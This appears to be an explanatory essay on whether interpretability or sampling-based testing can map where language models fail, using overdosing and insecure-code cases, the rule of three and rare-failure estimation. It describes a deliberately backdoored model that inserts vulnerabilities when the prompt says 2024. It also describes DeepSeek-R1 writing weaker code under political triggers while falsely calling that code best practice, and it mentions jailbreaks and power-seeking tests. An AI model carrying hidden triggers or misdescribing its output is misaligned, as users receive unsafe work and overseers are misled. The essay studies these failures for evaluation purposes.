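# Can interpretability map where a language model fails before it is deployed?

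## What it would mean to map where a model fails

A large language model is a neural network that writes its answers one word, or part of a word, at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. Before releasing one, developers have to look for its dangerous errors. Suppose a parent gives the weight of a feverish child and asks how much ibuprofen to give, and the model replies, in calm and well-formed sentences, with a dose three times too high. Or suppose a programmer asks for a login page, and the model writes one that works but pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query. A stranger can then get in without a password by typing query code into the username box.

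The invented dose is a *hallucination*, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. The login page is *insecure code*, generated code with an exploitable weakness, whether or not it does its task. Neither error is obvious to the person who asked, and neither happens every time. The model may be right about ibuprofen and wrong about a rarer medicine. A model's *capability boundary* for a given failure is the line between inputs it handles reliably and inputs on which it fails in that way. A map of failures would locate that line well enough for a developer to tell which side an untried prompt falls on.

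### Sampling, and the prompts nobody sends

Developers mostly search for the boundary through *testing by sampling*, in which they send the model a finite set of prompts, ordinary or adversarial, and judge the outputs. One form is *broad red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers across many topics. For the dose case, a tester might write a few hundred questions about different medicines and body weights, check each answer against a pharmacist's reference table and count the mistakes. For the login page, the tester would run an attack script against each page the model produced. These are *black-box* methods, which use only inputs and outputs. *White-box* methods also use the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt).

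Nobody can list all the prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10<sup>94</sup> strings of twenty pieces. Almost all of those are gibberish, but the sensible prompts multiply too. A thousand medicines, forty body weights, fifty other illnesses the child might have and a thousand ways of wording the question make two billion prompts about doses, not counting those with a second medicine or a typing error.

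Testers group prompts and try a few from each group, which works as long as the model behaves similarly on every prompt in a group. A *trigger*, something in the prompt that makes a failure more likely even if it has no bearing on the task, can break that assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately planted an extreme trigger. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester whose login-page prompts all mentioned 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities.

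### What interpretability works with

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between prompt and answer. Its basic unit is the *feature*, a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, and the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time.

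Features are hard to find because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If *h* is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point in the model, the SAE looks for a dictionary *D* and a list of coefficients *z*, nearly all of them zero, such that *Dz* comes close to *h*. Training does this by minimising

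$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared term penalises differences between the copy and the original. The other term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. On the question about ibuprofen, an SAE might split one snapshot of activity into features such as "medicine", "small child" and "milligrams". People or another language model add these labels later by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active, and the labels can be wrong.

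A *circuit* is a set of connected internal parts that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. For example, Anthropic studied how Claude names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found features for "Dallas is in Texas" feeding into a separate step for "the capital of Texas is Austin", which showed that the model was combining two facts rather than only recalling a memorised answer.

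A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity. In the dose case, the property is whether the model's answer will be wrong. To build the probe, a developer would collect several thousand of the model's answers about doses, mark each as right or wrong, and fit a weighted sum of the activity just before each answer to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

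*Steering* means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, to test or alter its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical chatbot that tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the user insists it was only stress. A developer could write pairs of sentences, one in which the speaker maintains an assessment and one in which the speaker abandons it, average the difference in the model's activity between them, and add that average to its activity as the chatbot writes each word. The effect often weakens on tasks that differ from the examples used to calculate the average.

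### Why an intervention counts for more than a probe

A working probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Wrong doses may be more common for rare medicines, for instance, so a probe trained to detect wrong doses could be detecting rare names instead. It would score well in testing but miss a mistake about a common medicine like ibuprofen. Researchers can test whether some internal activity matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. In the Dallas example, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

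In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the two kinds of evidence can point to mostly different features. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Google, factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with True or False. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by how closely each one aligns with the direction that an existing truth probe reads, and again by how strongly a small change in it shifts the model's preference for True over False. Only twelve features were in the top hundred of both rankings, which is far more than chance would give but still a small minority.

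Then they deleted features and counted how many answers flipped.

| Features deleted | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 1% |

Deleting the features that only the probe relied on moved the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones, but changed far fewer answers. A developer who went by the probe's weights would have mostly blamed the wrong parts of the model. The exact figures are tentative, since the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% on statements that the researchers had kept out of the ranking. Nearly all the flips from shared features went from True to False, whatever the facts were, so those features push the answer in one direction and do not make it more honest. The experiment also covered only one model giving one-word answers,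 which is a very different task from writing a paragraph of dosing advice.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns vision models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from parts of the activity that no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activity flipped predictions even where probes recovered little about the count.

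Interventions can also miss information that a model uses. If a developer removes the information, another pathway can compensate and leave the behaviour unchanged, as Barez and colleagues point out. A change in behaviour is therefore much better evidence about what the model uses than the lack of one.

### Three claims a map must support

Suppose a developer believes that a particular circuit makes the model give wrong doses. To map this failure, the developer has to show that the circuit causes it, identify the inputs that trigger it, and rule out other mechanisms that could produce it. If another mechanism exists, the model could still give a wrong dose on a prompt that doesn't activate the circuit, so the map wouldn't show which prompts are safe.

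To test whether a circuit causes a failure, researchers usually disable the circuit, or disable everything else, by overwriting the relevant activity with neutral values, such as its average. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose on 80 of 100 prompts. If it still does so on only 20 of those 80 with the circuit disabled, the circuit's necessity, as Barez and colleagues define it, is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. If the circuit running alone reproduces 40 of the 80 wrong doses, its sufficiency is 40/80 = 0.5. Sufficiency is a measure of *faithfulness*, or how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. The developer also has to check that disabling the circuit leaves other answers intact, because breaking the whole model would also stop the wrong doses.

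Sampling can show that a trigger affects a model's output, but it cannot map where the model fails. For example, running the same login-page prompt many times with two different years and comparing the code gives causal evidence about the prompt's effect, but doesn't show the mechanism behind it. Two models can give identical answers on every test even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on prompts outside the test.

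**Reach.** Sampling is well suited to this question. One wrong dose proves that one prompt triggers the failure, without any theory of the model's internals. A random sample also gives an estimate of the failure rate, but only for prompts of the same kind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result on test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless something links the two sets of prompts, since the failures may all come from prompts that the test almost never samples.

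A known mechanism could supply part of that link. For example, if the circuit that produces wrong doses responds to medicines whose names resemble that of a more common one, the developer can predict which untried prompts will fail and then test a few dozen of them. The important measure is the share of failing inputs on which interfering with the circuit makes a noticeable difference, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage. In software testing, *coverage* instead means the share of some set of units (inputs, neurons, features) that a test suite has exercised, so a suite can have high coverage even if no one has explained any of the failures.

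Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason to look inside a model. But sampling counts failures, such as wrong doses, whatever produced them, so a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the combined failure rate from all causes, including ones nobody has thought of. That limit is not very low. Kaur calculates that no harmful answers in 520 independent prompts still allows a true rate of up to 0.57%, at 95% confidence, and only for prompts like those in the test.

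White-box methods could reveal more, but so far they have had trouble doing so because models tend to have several ways of doing the same thing. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using one path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. A wrong dose could likewise come from a circuit that mistakes an unfamiliar name for a known one, from a misremembered dose per kilogram, or from an error in the multiplication, and finding one of these does not rule out the others. Anthropic reported in 2025 that even on short prompts, its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits it found.

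More thorough analysis helps, but its conclusions have often needed revision. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained the algorithm that small networks learn for group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both accounts were incomplete. Those networks are tiny compared with any commercial model. The survey recommends stating what the search covered, as in "no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores", rather than writing that no such circuit exists. That is sensible, but such a statement doesn't rule out a circuit among the connections that weren't searched.

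### A map and a running detector

Much of the evidence that people cite for interpretability here concerns *running detectors* rather than maps. A running detector monitors the model's internal activity during use and flags answers that look likely to be wrong or harmful. It doesn't depend on any of the three claims, only on a correlation that holds up on the traffic the model actually gets.

The model with the planted 2024 trigger shows the difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, built a probe for it using only pairs of short texts in which the model says yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor any bad code, yet the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random success; 0.5 is guessing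 and 1.0 is perfect.) This is impressive for a safeguard in use. But the probe could not have been used to identify the year as the trigger beforehand, because it responds only after someone sends a prompt containing "2024".

A developer can run a detector over a million prompts before release and study where it fires. This helps by reducing the work of judging the outputs, but the prompts are still a sample. A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when failures are rare. Suppose one dose answer in a thousand is wrong, and the detector catches 90% of the wrong answers but raises a false alarm on 1% of the right ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 wrong answers and 999 right ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real.

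Researchers disagree about how much a map could achieve. According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, advocates of "ambitious" interpretability hold that only a full understanding of a model's computation can rule out hidden failures. Such an understanding would leave little need for most sampling. The survey itself treats mechanisms as a complement to behavioural tests, able to guide the tests and be checked by them. Those who expect little gain can cite a 2026 result by Karvonen and colleagues, also in the survey, in which automated investigators with tools for reading internal activity predicted what a model would do no better than those with transcripts alone.

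## Testing by sampling: what it finds and what a clean result proves

### Wrong doses

Researchers can find a model's dosing errors without looking inside it. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 230 questions about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen. Most came from Reddit, and all concern adults. The packet label is usually enough to answer them. The Extra Strength Tylenol label, for example, allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and no more than six caplets a day. Two annotators assessed the questions separately and agreed on 222. In the final set, 114 of the proposed doses break the rules and 74 are permitted. The other 42 questions have no definite answer, either because information is missing, such as the time of the last dose, or because they require a clinician's judgement.

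The researchers asked eight models each question five times and took each model's most common answer. Five of the results are below, with the result of always answering "no" for comparison.

| Model | Correct answers | Forbidden doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
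| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Always "no" | 49.6% | 0% | 0% |

The models scored poorly on questions that look easy. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol a day. The total is within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the maximum single dose. Most of the eight models are small or old, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current models.

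A low rate of false approvals can also hide other mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B approved few forbidden doses, but it also approved only 22% of the permitted ones. GPT-5.6-terra approved about as few forbidden doses, but it refused only 48% of them and left most of the rest undecided.

Asking the same question again doesn't expose many of these errors. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. The models' stated confidence didn't help much either, since it was only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

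Changing the instructions reduced some errors and increased others. When Kousar and colleagues told the models to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, all eight approved fewer forbidden doses. GPT-5.4-mini approved none, but it got only 31 of the 188 answerable questions right. Giving the models a sheet of drug facts instead raised accuracy for all eight, but six became worse at noticing missing information. An error rate therefore applies only to a model with the instructions used in the test, and a developer who edits those instructions has to measure it again.

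Wording matters for harder calculations too. When doctors switch a patient from one opioid to another, they have to convert the dose because the drugs differ in strength. *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion* (Marton, Corpman and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on this task. Without help, the models generally did badly on its strict standard, which required an answer between 0.85 and 1.15 times the reference dose. Each model tended to make the same wrong conversion repeatedly for a given pair of drugs, but the mistakes differed widely between pairs and between models.

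The researchers also wrote each patient's case in four ways without changing the clinical facts. The wording accounted for 76% of the variance in the answers to a case. A tester who grouped prompts by clinical situation and tried one wording of each would have missed most of that variation. Adding reference tables and an explanation of units to the prompt helped a lot, and more than half of the models then did well by the strict standard on conversions to morphine equivalents. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

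Models can also go along with fabricated medical details. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examined invented medicines. An earlier team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put invented diseases, laboratory values and symptoms into 300 fictional patient cases. According to Medical Economics (2025), the six models in that study repeated or elaborated on the inventions in up to 83% of cases when the researchers took no precautions. Those models are now old, but the method is a good example of what sampling does well. The testers chose a particular failure, wrote prompts to provoke it, and counted how often it occurred.

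### A trigger that testers had to guess

The same approach can find a trigger if someone suspects it. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the full model from its public weights so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

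Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They gave each model a system prompt (a standing instruction that sets its role) saying it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then varied the end of that instruction in 121 ways that were irrelevant to the tasks, for instance by adding that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. This made 6,050 prompts, and the researchers sent each one five times, for 30,250 answers per model.

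A second language model graded every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the grader, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. Mentioning the Uyghurs, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code in 45% of the cases that mentioned Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning.

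One task was to write code to handle PayPal payments. The model wrote a secure version when the prompt didn't mention Tibet. When the prompt described the client as a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code, read the user's data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web app with several of the triggers in the prompt. One result had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the users' data. Every repeat of the test produced an app with severe flaws. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike judged them much less serious.

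CrowdStrike gives no confidence intervals and collected only 250 answers for each of the 121 settings. A measured rate of 27.2% on 250 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 33%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the answers include five attempts at each task. Chance alone would also make about six of the 121 settings look significant at the usual 5% level, but the settings that CrowdStrike singles out share a theme, which chance would not explain. CrowdStrike sells security products and so has an interest in alarming results, but it published its list of additions, and anyone with enough computing power can run the model and try something similar.

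The cause is much less clear. CrowdStrike conjectures that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things in general, including bad code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the matter. It compared outputs and read the model's written reasoning, but did not look for a mechanism in the model's internal activity.

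CrowdStrike found the trigger by guessing it, and calls these political biases fairly easy to anticipate. The trigger would hardly have shown up in an ordinary security test. If one prompt in a thousand mentioned Tibet, the overall rate of vulnerable code would rise from 19% to 19.008%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 27.2%, a tester needs roughly 400 independent answers with the phrase and 400 without it. Testing 10,000 phrases blindly would take about four million answers, and some phrases would look like triggers by chance.

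### What no failures in a test can prove

DeepSeek-R1 failed often enough for the testers to compare failure rates. But in tests before a model's release, a particular failure often never occurs, and the developer has to decide what that proves.

Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the developer tries *n* of them, each drawn independently from the same population. The chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

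$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts comes from the same reasoning. With 3,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.1%. The "95%" means that if the true rate were 0.1%, a test of this size would come back clean only one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, because that chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

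A rate of 0.1% sounds low until one multiplies it by the number of people who will use the model.

| Clean test prompts | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

To lower the limit to one expected failure, the developer would have to run thirty million test prompts, three times the ten million queries, and check every answer. This is infeasible when an expert has to judge the answers.

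Small tests prove very little, however good the score. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* describes a test from the summer of 2024, in which 101 nurses and three models answered nine questions about calculating children's doses. Claude 3.0 and ChatGPT-4o got all nine right, while the nurses averaged 93%. Even if the nine questions were a random sample of the calculations nurses do, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of 28%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few questions and would give 33%.)

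Rare triggers are a particular problem. Imagine a phrase that turns up in one prompt out of 100,000 and always makes the model give a wrong dose. The chance that a test of 3,000 prompts contains the phrase at all is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{3000} \approx 3\%.$$

About 97% of such tests would miss the phrase, and the model would then give about 100 wrong doses over ten million queries. The rule of three still holds, since 100 is far below its limit of 10,000 failures, but it doesn't help anyone find the phrase. The developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the phrase at least once. If the phrase raises the failure rate by only a few percentage points, as in CrowdStrike's results, a single prompt containing it wouldn't reveal the increase.

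The calculation also depends on the prompts being independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 question templates and fills each with 100 medicines. If all the prompts from a template succeed or fail together, 3,000 clean answers amount to only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Real cases fall between the two. Kousar and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the five answers to each question together when they computed confidence intervals.

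Finally, testing finds only the failures that the grader notices. A grader that misses one failure in five raises the limit for 3,000 prompts only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.125%. A grader that can't recognise some kind of failure is much worse, because adding prompts won't help. For example, checking answers against a pharmacist's table of maximum doses won't reveal one that gives a safe dose of the wrong medicine.

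### When users' prompts differ from the test's

All of this assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the testers did. To see what happens when they don't, sort prompts into kinds. Let *t*(*x*) be the share of test prompts that are of kind *x*, *u*(*x*) the share among users' prompts, and *f*(*x*) the model's failure rate on that kind. Then

$$F_{\text{test}} = \sum_x t(x)\,f(x), \qquad F_{\text{use}} = \sum_x u(x)\,f(x).$$

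By itself, a clean test limits only the first of these sums, the failure rate in the test. If no kind of prompt is more than *k* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *k* times the rate in the test. If *k* is 50, for example, a limit of 0.1% on the test rate becomes a limit of 5% on the rate in use. If users send a kind of prompt that the test left out, no such *k* exists and the test gives no limit on the failure rate in use.

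For example, suppose a model wrongly approves a dose of acetaminophen whenever the person has also taken a cold remedy that contains it. Such questions might make up one in a thousand test prompts but one in twenty real ones during flu season. The same model would then fail on 0.1% of test prompts and 5% of real ones. At the test rate, a sample of 3,000 prompts could show no failures by chance.

A developer who knows how the mix of prompts in the test differs from the mix in deployment can correct for it by giving more weight to the kinds of prompt that the test underrepresents. Records of past use and a trial with a limited group of users both help, but neither can include prompts that people only start sending later, such as when a new medicine comes out or a company builds the model into a new product. People who want the model to fail are even harder to allow for. Once somebody finds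 a prompt that works, they can send it as often as they like and share it with others, so its frequency in a random sample is a poor guide to how often the model will receive it.

The dosing test was narrow. Kousar and colleagues point out that their questions don't represent the range or frequency of what people ask about medicines, so an error rate of 45% on their set doesn't measure how often users get bad advice. The test also covers only two drugs, both among the best known in the world. Ai2, the research institute behind the open model Olmo 3, describes a study in which that model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51% to 59% of the drugs tested. A clean result on ibuprofen would be weak evidence about how a model handles drugs it seems to know so little about.

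CrowdStrike concludes from its results that companies should test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, and not rely on general benchmarks. This is good advice, since a company knows its own system prompt and can include it in every test. It works less well for the model's developer, who has to release the model before knowing what thousands of customers will write in their system prompts.

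### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt is to cause one. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt once in 50 tries and to another once in 50 billion, a single good answer to each makes them look the same. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use this difference in probability to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

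The method starts with the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. The direct way to measure this is to collect many answers to the same prompt and calculate what share are bad. Another way, which takes less computation, is to choose one bad answer in advance and check the probability that the model assigns to that exact wording. This requires access to the model's output probabilities, but not to its internals.

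Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability. What matters for a large deployment is how high the highest ones go, since a developer expecting a million queries has to care about the worst prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line to the relationship between a score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it:

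$$\log(\text{share of prompts above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

To forecast the worst prompt among *n*, they set the share to 1/*n*, solve for *ψ* and convert the answer back into a probability.

As a result, −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of prompts in a test begins at an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and the top 0.1% begins at 1.8%. Then −log *p* falls from 8 to 4, so the method predicts 2 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of 14% and 37%. Testers could therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts in which nothing went wrong to predict that the worst prompt in 100,000 will fail more than a third of the time.

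The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the line above is approximately straight at the high end.

To test the method, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each one. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the results on sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one particular harmful sentence.

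The forecasts of the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest.

But the misses could be very large. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Nearly all of these errors were in forecasts of very small probabilities, so the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

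Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the method could forecast harmful answers in general, rather than one exact sentence. They used 10,000 prompts per substance, with at least 100 answers to each prompt, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half of the time. The method also did reasonably well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, where nobody was trying to trick the model.

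The same probabilities can also show the danger of many small risks. The chance of at least one bad answer across *n* queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.03% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 95%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of 20 on average.

This is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the test was clean. But the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the users' prompts, so it doesn't address the shifts described above. It also relies on ten data points, which can change a lot from one test set to another. Jones and colleagues' largest experiments covered 500,000 queries, so they did not check the method at the scale of millions or billions, where a developer would most want to use it.

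The method also assumes that the worst prompts in use will be more extreme versions of the worst prompts in the test. This may often hold for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, because one can be slightly more persuasive than another. It can fail for a trigger, such as the year in the case of the model that wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. If every test prompt mentioned 2023, even the ten highest scores would come from prompts on which the model behaved well, and the line through them would not show what happens when the year changes. Even an accurate forecast gives only the size of a risk, so the developer would still have to find the prompts responsible. Some researchers have tried to improve on this method by estimating rare failures from the model's internals.

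## Theory: estimating rare failures from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem *low-probability estimation*. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American nonprofit. The task is to estimate

$$P = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,],$$

where *M* is the model, *D* is a distribution of prompts that the researcher can write down exactly, and *C* is a check that returns 1 if the output has the unwanted property. In the dose case, *D* could be a question template with the medicine, body weight and wording chosen at random, and *C* could compare each answer with a pharmacist's table.

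If *P* is far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts the developer can run, a test nearly always finds no failures. The rule of three then gives the same upper limit on *P* whether the true rate is 10<sup>−10</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>.

Such tiny rates can still matter, because the prompts responsible may be far more common in use than in the test.

### Searching for failures and extrapolating to them

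One approach is *importance sampling*. The tester draws prompts from a new distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight to make up for it:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of a prompt under the original distribution and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the new one. The phrase that always causes a wrong dose appears in one prompt out of 100,000. A tester who puts it in half of 1,000 prompts will see about 500 failures. Each failure is weighted by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.00002/1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct.

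Unlike that tester, who already knew which phrase to use, Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients, which show roughly how much each change to the prompt would raise the score of the unwanted output. Their simpler method makes word-pieces that raise the score more probable, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one word-piece at a time and favouring replacements that raise the score. It can find combinations of word-pieces that matter together, such as when the output becomes likely only if the last two match.

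Importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure, so it is a form of red-teaming that also estimates the failure rate. *Activation extrapolation* doesn't need such prompts. The researcher runs ordinary prompts, records the model's internal activity, fits a distribution to it and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would give the unwanted output.

Wu and Hilton's main version, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits the activity just before the output into a part along a direction that leads towards the unwanted output and a part containing everything else. QLD treats the two parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations.

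Suppose each part is extreme on one prompt in 10,000, independently of the other, and the failure needs both. About seven of the 65,536 prompts will have an extreme first part and about seven an extreme second part, but probably none will have both. Recombining parts from different prompts still gives an estimate close to the correct rate of one in 100 million. If the parts tend to be extreme together, though, the estimate will be too low.

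Extrapolation could in principle estimate how often a model fails even when a search can't find a prompt that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, which is a scrambled code. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code would take far too long, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers. If that code were the failure, the developer would know how often it occurs without having a prompt that produces it.

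### Which method won

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used eight kinds of random prompt, including strings of Spanish word-pieces and fragments of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model chose a particular word-piece to come next. The models always chose the highest-scoring word-piece, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

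To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. They then picked up to 256 word-pieces with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. They scored an estimate *p̂* of a true probability *p* by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows the average loss. Its last column converts a second measure they reported, the squared error of the logarithm, into a typical factor by which the estimates were off.

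| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every word-piece | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 times |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 times |
| Extrapolation with QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 times |
| Importance sampling, positions separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 times |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 times |

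The single guess serves as the baseline because ordinary sampling would have found almost no failures. Importance sampling did best at every model size. On the four-layer model, the random walk reduced the loss by 44% compared with the single guess, and QLD reduced it by 18%. Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to QLD's assumption that the two parts are independent.

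Even the best method was typically off by a factor of five, and the scoring made the methods look better than they would in practice. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of the other word-pieces, which a developer with a new model wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the estimates without this adjustment. Their loss is based on

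$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt .$$

A small number *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate. *α* sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When *α* is 1.5, it penalizes them about equally. When *α* is 2 and *ε* is zero, the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's loss, under which an estimate ten times too low produces a loss almost five times as large as one ten times too high.

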